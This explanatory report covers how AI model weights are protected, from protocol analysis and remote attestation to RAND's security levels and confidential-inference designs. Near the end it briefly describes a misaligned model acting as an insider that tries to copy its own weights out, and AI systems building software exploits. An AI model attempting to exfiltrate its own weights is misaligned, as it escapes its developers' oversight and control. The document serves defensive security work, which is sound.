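# Protecting AI models with protocol analysis, systems security and trusted computing

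## What has to be protected, and the security ideas used to protect it

AI model security is a branch of computer security that protects trained models, and the machines that train and run them, from people who want to copy or tamper with them. Most attention goes to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other hardware, without the owner's involvement or the monitoring the owner applies to customers.

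Much of the defence comes from research older than large AI models. Cryptographers have studied for decades how computers on a hostile network can agree on keys and verify each other's identity. Designers of operating systems and processors have worked on isolating programs that share a machine. Trusted computing adds a chip that encrypts a program's memory and signs a statement identifying the program it is running, so that a remote party can check the statement before sending a secret.

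### The assets

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, estimates that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up about 1 TB, which fits on an ordinary solid-state drive. Copying it takes 800 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits per second, but a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second. An owner can therefore slow a thief considerably by capping outgoing traffic. Anthropic's short companion piece, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, mentions such a cap as a possible later safeguard for servers that hold readable weights.

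Training code and training data exist before the weights and also need protection. The code contains methods that competitors would like to have, and the data may be private or expensive. Tampering matters as much as theft, because someone who secretly alters the code or data can change how the finished model behaves.

Prompts and the model's answers belong to yet another party, the user. A company that sends contracts or medical records to a model wants to keep them from the cloud operator, and perhaps from the model's developer.

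The last asset is the cluster: the servers, the GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic), the network, the administrators' accounts and the machines that build the software. An intruder who controls the cluster can read any data it processes unencrypted and can run their own jobs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the build machines as an especially valuable target, because malicious code inserted there ends up in the program that decrypts the weights.

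A model's weights can't stay encrypted all the time, because running the model means multiplying them by the user's input, and the processor needs their actual values to do that. Homomorphic encryption is a family of methods for computing on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models require. So there is always some place where the weights are unencrypted, and the practical problem is to make that place small and hard to get into.

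### The path of the weights through a server

On a conventional server, the disk and the network connection may both be encrypted, but the weights are still readable in main memory, where the host can copy them. "Host" here means the physical server, its operating system and its hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), all of which the cloud operator controls.

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region that the processor isolates so that the host should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. On current servers, the TEE is often a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how data move from this virtual machine to the GPU. The GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver inside the virtual machine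 encrypts the data again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts the ciphertext in an area of ordinary shared memory called a "bounce buffer". The GPU fetches the ciphertext from there and decrypts it inside its own protected memory.

| Stage | Form of the weights | What guards them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Ciphertext | The owner's data key |
| Network and host's ordinary memory | Ciphertext | The owner's data key |
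| TEE on the main processor | Readable by the program inside; the processor encrypts what it writes to memory chips | Processor isolation and memory encryption |
| Bounce buffer and the bus to the GPU | Ciphertext | A session key shared by driver and GPU |
| GPU memory | In the clear | The GPU's access controls |
| Links between GPUs | In the clear on Hopper, ciphertext on Blackwell | Physical security on Hopper, link encryption on Blackwell |

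The bottom row matters for large models because no single Hopper or Blackwell GPU holds 1 TB. A server has to split a model that size across several GPUs and pass intermediate results between them. On Hopper, that traffic crosses the links unencrypted. VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors.

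If the GPU can obtain the owner's key directly, the main processor only forwards ciphertext and needs no TEE of its own. If the accelerator has no confidential mode, engineers can attach it to a TEE on the main processor, but the weights then cross the bus unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement "is not airtight".

### Stating what a defence is for

A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to be able to do and which attacks are out of scope. NVIDIA's threat model, as described by Nertney and Mandakolathur, covers software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the cryptography, the rollback of software to older versions, and the rollback or replay of data. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. A laboratory that breaks the product with expensive equipment may therefore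 not have disproved any of NVIDIA's security claims, even though a customer's weights could leak through the same attack.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For weights on a conventional cloud server, it includes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the operator's administrative tools. Confidential computing aims to remove these from the base, leaving the processor and GPU, their firmware, and whatever runs inside the TEE. Designers can choose how much software to put there. If the TEE is a whole virtual machine, it includes a complete guest operating system. Anthropic describes a design in which only a small loader handles readable weights, while most of the serving software, which changes often, stays outside the TEE.

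The bus between the processor and GPU is the easiest place to see what properties a defence must provide. Suppose an attacker clips a bus analyser, a common debugging tool, onto this bus.

Confidentiality means that the attacker cannot read the data. NVIDIA encrypts the traffic with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, using a 256-bit key. Each message also uses a different 96-bit number, the initialization vector, because otherwise encrypting the same message twice would give the same ciphertext, and an attacker could tell that the message had been repeated.

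Integrity means that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. Encryption alone doesn't guarantee this, because flipping bits in a ciphertext changes the decrypted data, possibly without an error. AES-GCM attaches a tag computed from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two don't match. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of guarantee from the integrity of a computation, which means that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input.

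Freshness is the guarantee that data or a message is current and not a replayed old copy. Without it, an attacker can record a message and send it again an hour later without forging anything, because the ciphertext is genuine and the tag is correct. Freshness is the easiest of these properties to leave out, because everything appears to work without it. On NVIDIA's bus, each end keeps its own counter for the initialization vector, and the receiver decrypts with its own value, ignoring any value sent with the message. By the time an attacker replays a message, the receiver's counter has advanced, so the tag check fails.

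### The attacker who controls the network

A protocol is a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages, for instance to agree on a key. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) introduced the standard adversary for judging protocols. This "saboteur" can obtain, alter and replay any message on the network, and can impersonate other users. He is also a legitimate user, so he can start conversations with others and they can start conversations with him. He cannot break the encryption, which the model treats as perfect, so any attack that succeeds is due to a flaw in the protocol.

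Such faults occur in very short protocols. In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted with Bob's public key, and Bob confirms receipt by returning the secret encrypted with the sender's public key. The sender's name is not encrypted, so an intruder can copy Alice's ciphertext and send it to Bob with the intruder's name in place of Alice's. Bob follows the protocol, decrypts the secret, and sends it back encrypted with the intruder's public key.

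Putting the sender's name inside the encryption, next to the secret, fixes this, and Dolev and Yao proved the fixed version secure in their model. They then showed that adding a second layer of encryption to the fixed version lets the intruder break it again, even though the extra layer seems like it could only help. They concluded that informal arguments for a protocol's security "are prone to errors".

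A better-known case took much longer to surface. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 by which two parties use public keys to prove their identities to each other. It uses nonces, random numbers made for a single run. Leaving aside how the parties fetch each other's public keys, it has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob a nonce Nₐ and her name, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob returns Nₐ with a nonce of his own, N_b, encrypted for Alice.
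3. Alice returns N_b, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Nₐ and only Alice could have read N_b, so each seems to have proved who they are. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed otherwise. Alice starts an ordinary session with an intruder, who is a registered user like anyone else:

1. The intruder decrypts Alice's first message, re-encrypts Nₐ and her name for Bob, and so opens a session with Bob as "Alice".
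2. Bob replies with Nₐ and N_b, encrypted for Alice. The intruder cannot read this, but forwards it to her unchanged.
3. Alice has been waiting for exactly such a message from the intruder. She decrypts it and sends N_b back, encrypted for him.
4. The intruder now knows N_b and sends it on to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice.

Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, the intruder can now order a transfer out of Alice's account. Adding Bob's name to his reply, the second message, fixes the protocol, because Alice then sees "Bob" where she expected the intruder's name and stops.

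Experts had examined this protocol closely for 17 years. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco had found a different weakness in 1981, that the protocol did not guarantee the public keys were fresh. Other specialists had proposed using the two nonces as proof of identity in later messages, which Lowe's attack makes dangerous. In the designers' defence, the attack works only if Alice chooses to contact a dishonest registered user, so it is not possible in a threat model that includes only outsiders. That defence does not apply to AI in the cloud, because the host legitimately takes part in every connection and is the party to guard against.

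A year later, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) described how the attack could be found with FDR, a program that searches through the possible behaviours of a system. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a small system with few participants, and Lowe then proved by hand that if the protocol is secure in that system, it is secure in a system of any size. Machine-checked reasoning of this kind, which assumes that the cryptography is perfect and that the attacker controls the network, is now called symbolic analysis.

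### TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security, or TLS, is the protocol behind secure web connections, and attestation systems commonly build on it. The current standard is Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, a text of May 2026 that makes small changes to the original 2018 version. Its security goals assume an attacker with "complete control of the network". A typical connection opens like this:

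1. The client sends a random number, the ciphers it supports and a key share. In the common Diffie-Hellman method the client picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ, where g is public and working back from gᵃ to *a* is infeasible.
2. The server chooses the cipher and replies with its own share, gᵇ. Both sides can now compute gᵃᵇ, which an eavesdropper cannot, and they derive their keys from it. Everything after this point travels encrypted.
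3. The server sends its certificate, which ties its name to a long-term public key, and then a signature over the entire handshake so far, made with the matching private key.
4. The server sends a "Finished" message, a checksum over the handshake that only someone with the shared keys can compute. The client checks all of this and sends a Finished message of its own.

The signature in step 3 protects against an attacker in the middle who substitutes his own key shares. The client and server would then see different handshakes, so the server's signature over its version would not verify against the client's. Like Lowe's repair, this works by tying an identity to this particular exchange. The new random numbers and key shares make the exchange fresh, and the 2026 text forbids reusing a key share in another connection.

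An important limit of TLS for AI models is that it establishes only that the other end holds a certain private key, not what software is running there. A server infected with malware can still complete the handshake, as can a virtual machine whose hypervisor is copying its memory.

### From a chip's signature to a decryption key

Remote attestation fills that gap. A chip signs measurements of the software or firmware that was loaded, so that a distant party can check what is running. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the program changes. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023, sets out the general scheme. One of its reference cases is protecting a machine-learning model, where the service that holds the model releases it,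 or the key to an encrypted copy, only to a device that has passed attestation.

Startup software runs in layers, and each layer measures the next by hashing it before starting it. The firmware hashes the bootloader, and the bootloader hashes the operating system kernel. A chip can combine these hashes into one value by computing, at each step, new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component). A later layer can add to that value but cannot remove earlier measurements from it.

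With a weight owner, a cloud host and a chip maker, the sequence runs as follows.

1. The chip maker equips each processor with a private attestation key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The weight owner encrypts the weights with a data key and uploads the ciphertext to the cloud host. The data key stays on the owner's key server. The owner also builds the loader, the program that will decrypt the weights, and records the measurement it should produce.
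3. The cloud host starts the loader in a TEE. The processor isolates the memory and measures what it loaded.
4. The loader generates a new key pair and contacts the owner's key server over the host's network. The key server sends a nonce.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and the loader's public key.
6. The key server checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the record.
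7. If everything agrees, the key server encrypts the data key with the loader's public key and sends it. The host carries this message but cannot open it.
8. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU, after checking the GPU's own signed report.

Steps 6 and 7 are key release, in which a decryption key is handed over only after attestation succeeds. The signed report has to include the loader's public key for much the same reason that Bob's message has to include his name. If the public key were sent separately, the host could pair a genuine report with a public key of its own and obtain the data key.

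The nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the key server asked for it, but not when the measurement took place. Birkholz and colleagues note that the values in a report, such as those stored at startup, may be much older than the signature. If an attacker exploits a bug in the loader once it is running, the startup measurement does not change and the report still looks right.

### Who must still be trusted

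The weight owner trusts the chip maker almost completely. The maker designed the isolation, wrote the firmware and certified the attestation keys. If one of those keys leaks, from the factory or from a chip, an attacker can use it to sign a report for a TEE that does not exist, and the key server will send the data key to the attacker's ordinary computer. When the weights move on to another company's GPU, the owner has to trust that company too.

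A valid signature also proves only that some genuine chip made the report, and an attacker could have bought that chip and set it up on a workbench. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a manufacturer's endorsement alone where only certain devices should have access. They describe verifiers that accept only chips on a known list, or chips that the owner has endorsed separately.

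The owner's organisation is also part of the trusted computing base. The loader must not leak what it decrypts, and the finished program has to match the source code that people reviewed. The key server is easier to attack than the cryptography around it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who steals a cloud administrator account and makes a simple edit to the key service's policy, which gives the attacker permission to decrypt without attacking a TEE. For models that need SL4 or SL5, the top two of RAND's five security levels for weights, they propose running the key service inside the TEE.

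The arrangement was meant to remove the need to trust the cloud host, but it does so only partly. The host can still cut the power, which attestation cannot prevent. It also has physical access to the machines, and researchers have defeated memory encryption by fitting a small circuit, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. Anthropic writes in its plans that methods for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator are not yet well established, and that in the meantime it will rely on its compute providers to secure both the data centre and the hypervisor.

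## Expert assessments of how model weights could be stolen

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one, and describes five levels of defence, SL1 to SL5. AI developers and their critics use these levels to rate the protection of model weights.

The team relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and four more had done so earlier. The other fourteen were national-security officials, people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. The team also used academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

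RAND uses "attack vector" to mean a single technique that brings a thief closer to the weights. A real theft would normally combine several. RAND listed a technique if its team found a documented use of it against any real digital system, if several experts testified to secret uses, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The list runs from unpatched software and exposed passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. It covers only theft, so it leaves out poisoned training data and other tampering.

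### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by "operational capacity" (OC), which combines people, skill, time, money and existing access. Each security level has the same number as the class of attacker it should stop.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
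| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders are hard to place in this table because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment.

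### What the feasibility scores mean

For every vector, the experts estimated the chance that one operation of a given class would succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. These three rows come from RAND's full table:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
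| Getting an agent hired by the developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetrating the physical security of hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. In 2024 the experts thought a lone professional would probably fail to find and use one, while a team of ten would probably succeed. They saw planting an employee as something states do, and gave even OC4 only about an even chance of succeeding. The last row matters most for confidential computing because it covers attacks on protected chips by someone with physical access to the machine. The experts gave even the best-resourced states only a 3 for these attacks.

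Nine attack vectors score 1 for the three lower classes of attacker and more than 1 for at least one of the state classes (RAND's text counts eight). They include side channels, armed break-ins and evading a building's access controls. A company that plans only for criminals might reasonably ignore all nine.

Each score is for an attack on a target with SL1 defences, roughly those of an average technology company, plus whatever specific barrier the attack is meant to defeat. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the thief, even if it doesn't steal the weights. The scores are therefore not the odds of losing the weights, and multiplying them together would not give a meaningful probability of a complete theft.

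The scoring was also looser than a table of whole numbers suggests. RAND showed the experts tentative scores and asked for corrections, which may have pulled their answers towards the draft. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The team then settled on what it calls a "center of mass" of opinion and published no ranges. Opinions differed most about OC4 and OC5, which have the least public evidence, so there may have been much more disagreement behind a 3 in those columns than behind a 3 for amateurs.

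When RAND assigned defences to levels, it treated a score of 1 as infeasible, but an attack with a 1% chance of success also scores 1. If someone tries such an attack 100 times, independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. They wouldn't aim them all at one company, but repeated attempts still matter more than the table shows, and RAND itself warns that they raise the overall odds of success.

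RAND argues that a count of real break-ins would be badly biased, because many of its national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is a good reason to ask experts instead. It also means that outsiders have little to check the experts against, so the scores are best read as a ranking of the experts' concerns.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

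RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack vector that the defence addresses, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level includes all the defences from the levels below it. The defences in SL1 and SL2 are mostly good corporate practice, such as updating software promptly, using multifactor authentication and keeping weights off laptops.

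SL3 is meant to leave an attacker very few ways to get in. The developer keeps the weights in central, restricted storage, and staff reach them only through narrow software interfaces that make copying hard. The most sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. An elite outside team with access to the system's design and code tests its security by attacking it, and two independent layers of security protect the weights.

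At SL4 the developer stops relying on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, and machines run only approved programs. The security team needs to be able to find zero-days itself. The number of independent layers rises to four. SL4 also adds confidential computing "when available".

SL5 requires the developer to keep all weights that are not in production use on a completely isolated network and to supervise anyone who goes near the hardware. The developer must formally verify key hardware components, which means proving mathematically that the design behaves as specified, and make every answer take the same time so that response times leak no information. It must also buy parts only from extremely reliable suppliers or make them itself, and protect the weights with eight independent layers of security.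 RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national-security agencies.

The experts disagreed on many points at these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable. They agreed overwhelmingly on only two points, sound basic infrastructure and confidential computing. RAND judged confidential computing feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

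That agreement has limits. Confidential computing helps against an attacker who has taken over the host, for instance through a zero-day in the hypervisor, but it offers little protection against a bribed employee authorized to approve a new loader. RAND scores bribery 4 for OC3 and OC4 and 5 for OC5.

### Know-how is harder to contain than a file

Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, but a thief who learns how the developer trained it can reuse the methods on every later model, given enough computers and skilled people. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's scale to these "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computation that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months.

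A cap on outgoing traffic can't stop an idea that fits into a few sentences from leaking, and valuable insights can be that short. Workshop participants told the RAND team that something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Insights are also spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and many people need them to do their jobs.

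Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors. They took 38 from the weight report, reworking some of them, and added six:

- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- former employees
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are based on dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive work informally, on a need-to-know basis. ISL3 requires formal compartments with lists of authorised people. ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically and adds radio shielding, travel rules and limits on remote work. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one top compartment, and staff may have to live on site.

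The evidence is thinner here than for weights. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten by correspondence, and the team interviewed eight people at greater length. The experts rated each attack as feasible or not, and the team converted the totals to a five-point scale. The scores therefore seem to reflect how many experts thought an attack was possible, whereas the 2024 figures were probabilities of success. Only one participant is listed as an expert in AI research, the work that ISL4 and ISL5 would disrupt most.

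### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort with participants from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

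The draft describes a network with no outside connections. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the systems that touch the weights directly. Only tested and signed code runs there. A physical limit on bandwidth at each enclave's edge should stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails, so staff have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. The bandwidth limit could rule out training one model across several sites, a problem the draft lists as an open question.

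Current chips also fall short of the draft. Thiergart and colleagues want the GPU or other accelerator to protect its own memory whatever the host does. But on NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checking depend on a TEE in the main processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The drafters also found no mechanism in current products to prevent "composition attacks", in which someone combines individually permitted operations to extract data. New hardware features take years to develop, so a developer that waits until it needs them will be too late to influence their design.

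The network in the draft serves development, training and a company's internal use of its models. RAND had likewise exempted production use from full isolation and called for more research on serving customers at SL5. So neither document shows how to offer a public chatbot at SL5. The draft mainly considers a company that uses its most valuable model internally for AI research and would therefore lose less business by isolating it.

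Better chips cannot remove the risk posed by staff. The draft sets up five tiers of vetting and requires two people to be present for the most sensitive work, but it expresses doubt that a private company can vet employees well enough without government help.

### Where developers stand

A claim to be "at SL3" can mean that a system would probably defeat a certain class of attacker, which is how RAND defines a level, or that it has the measures RAND lists as a benchmark. An auditor can check for the measures, but only a serious attack by an attacker of that class would show directly whether the system can defeat one.

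*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier developers broadly at SL3. It notes that Anthropic has some controls closer to SL4, including a list of permitted programs and caps on outgoing traffic, although Anthropic enforces the caps at the network level and SL4 calls for enforcing them in hardware. The essay gives no method for its overall estimate, so the estimate is one informed outsider's opinion. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5.

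Outsiders can learn about developers' security intentions from their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the independent AI evaluator METR, found provisions on weight security in 11 developers' policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) says that security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be necessary for a model that can stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or for one that can automate AI research. But Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to it alone.

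Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stopped to build defences while others carried on, those with the weakest protection would set the pace. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company had earlier promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. It has dropped that promise without lowering its existing protections. Instead, it has committed to "moonshot" research on defending against the best-resourced attackers, and it reported in April 2026 that the projects had begun. The argument explains why a company might hesitate to pay for SL4 on its own, but the weights remain just as easy to steal in the meantime.

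The critics' best argument is that strict security slows research and burdens staff. RAND's interviewees disagreed most about measures that would slow research or restrict collaboration. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which wants much stronger security, warns that proposals that ignore the burden on staff will only produce more inertia. It proposes starting with the riskiest internal models and leaving the rest for later. RAND points to narrow interfaces, which let researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. The task force proposes starting now on buildings and chips, which take years, and postponing the most disruptive rules until a developer decides it needs them.

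These replies address part of the objection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants in the insights workshop generally agreed that strong security was both necessary and expensive, though they differed on which to stress. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular secret was worth the expense, which a security scale can't settle.

A related complaint is that the five levels look more exact than the knowledge behind them. RAND concedes much of this, describing the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime and warning that a rigid list can distract an organisation from its own weak points. Company policies have nevertheless adopted the levels as shorthand, and "SL4" can easily be mistaken for a measurement.

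### Software flaws found by AI

RAND's attacker classes are based on the assumption that finding new flaws takes skilled people and time. AI systems have weakened that assumption. *Pending Mythos Release Presents Unique Security Concerns*, a June 2026 brief from the security company ZeroFox, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model built 181 exploits (code that turns a flaw into a working attack) for the Firefox browser on its own in one set of tests. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that the time from discovering a flaw to confirming an exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026, which leaves defenders far less time to install a fix.

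The scores for zero-days are probably the most outdated. RAND put an asterisk on the vectors it expected to change very quickly, including social engineering and AI-specific attacks, but not on zero-days. In 2024 it rated a lone professional with $10,000 a 2 for finding one, but that person can now pay for much of the skill that used to require a team. The July 2026 report reprints the attacker classes unchanged, and its workshop took place about a year before Mythos Preview.

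Limited evidence from actual misuse suggests the same. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes AI moving "from assistant to orchestrator" in operations by suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarizes the cyber cases as cheaper attacks, "not new ones". It adds that, apart from one case of copying a model through its answers, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable model families. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the strongest systems.

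Cheaper expertise helps attackers with some of the attacks in RAND's table more than others. It helps most with finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving employees by message. It does not give them a wiretap on a telephone network, legal cover from a government or an agent with a convincing career history. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 and expects AI to strengthen less-resourced attackers in particular.

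ZeroFox judged that Mythos Preview would almost certainly have limited success against systems with robust, layered defences. If so, the case for RAND's independent layers is now stronger, because an attacker with many zero-days still has to get through every layer. But the judgement concerned one model in June 2026, and it does not establish how many layers will be enough against that model's successors.

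Defenders can use the same tools. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, some security experts and open-source developers told Fortune (2026) that a general release would make the world safer, because everyone could find and repair their own flaws. This approach works for software that its owners can patch quickly, but it helps less with flaws built into processors, which may stay in service for years.

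The model itself is also a potential attacker, which the 2024 classes leave out. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider that might try to copy its own weights out. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

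## Published designs for keeping weights encrypted until use

RAND recommended confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 but gave only brief directions for using it. In June 2025, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic published a fuller design for serving a model whose weights stay encrypted until they reach a TEE. Pattern Labs' chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so the two documents are not independent endorsements of confidential computing.

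The design assumes an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage bucket outside the TEE. It has three parts: a procedure for encrypting the finished model, a service that runs it, and an environment for building the protected code. It covers only running the model, so a careless backup of the weights would defeat it.

### Encrypting the model

The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in a key server. The key server handles only a few bytes, and the encrypted weights can be kept in ordinary cloud storage.

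Training normally ends outside a TEE, so a readable copy of the weights exists before they are encrypted. The owner can harden the training machines and destroy that copy after encrypting the weights. The owner could instead train inside a TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave that design to others.

The owner also has to decide where the key server runs. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient and often has built-in support for checking attestation, but it is exposed to the provider and to the stolen-account attack described earlier. Running the key server on the owner's own machine avoids this exposure, but the owner then has to write code that checks attestation reports correctly, and the traffic has to cross an outside network. The owner can also run the key server inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. However, some TEEs have no permanent storage, so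 the key server might have to keep running and hold its keys in encrypted memory, where a restart would wipe them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption, wherever the key server runs. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline until a server needs to load the weights.

### Running the model

The cloud provider's programs start the TEE. They also carry its messages, because the TEE's only outside connection is a tunnel to the host. The key release sequence described earlier runs through this tunnel.

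Anyone who obtains a copy of the loader can reverse-engineer it, so it must contain no keys and no details of the model's architecture. Without those details, one generic loader can serve many models and rarely needs to change. This saves work, because every change produces a new measurement that the owner must add to the key server's list.

The loader then passes the weights to the accelerator. If the accelerator has no TEE, engineers can restrict access to it, such as by letting only certain processor cores communicate with it. On any accelerator, they have to switch off debugging features, such as memory dumps, that could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave the links between accelerators out of scope, which is a sizeable omission for the largest models.

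### Building the loader

The owner, the provider and the user all have an interest in what the loader does with the data it decrypts, so the design lets them read the loader's source code. They also need to know that the compiled loader matches that code. The cleanest way to check is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the loader separately and they compare the results bit by bit. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the loader into the image that the TEE starts. If the build isn't reproducible, the parties can use software that compares the compiled loader with its source, or adopt a loader that outsiders have already checked.

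A TEE's build tools also need to be secure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk whose speakers found that the vendor's website delivered the build tools for one kind of TEE over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have added malware to the tools during the download.

### Two kinds of risk

The hardware and platform carry systemic risks. For example, a flaw in a processor's memory isolation may let the host read the weights, however well the owner has written the loader. The owner can do little about such flaws except install fixes quickly and, at SL5, employ people to look for them before attackers find them.

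Introduced risks come from what the operator builds and configures. For example, the owner might replace a loader after finding a bug in it, but forget to remove the old loader's measurement from the key server's list of approved measurements. An attacker could then start the old loader on a genuine chip, pass attestation, receive the key, and use the bug to read the weights, all without breaking the chip or the cryptography.

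The boundary between the two is unclear. Pattern Labs and Anthropic classify a key server's failure to check attestation signatures correctly as a systemic risk, but an owner who runs a custom key server is responsible for that code.

Readers of a design document can follow the weights and keys through each step and confirm that, on paper, the host never has both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. The document can't show whether anyone has built the system that way, whether the loader has bugs, or whether the chip isolates memory as its maker promises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that their list of threats is not a comprehensive security review.

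### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard with working code for model owners whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. The owner sets conditions that a customer's server must meet before it can decrypt the weights. The owner can later withdraw access, which stops the next key release but can't recall weights that someone has already copied.

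*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an exchange that closely follows the key release sequence given earlier, with a key broker acting as the owner's key server. The owner's conditions can require a signed report from the GPU as well as the processor, and the broker also checks for revoked certificates.

The public demonstration tests much less than this. It runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 cases in the accompanying test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates, and the suite skips all cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Passing therefore shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but not that a particular server's chips produce sound evidence.

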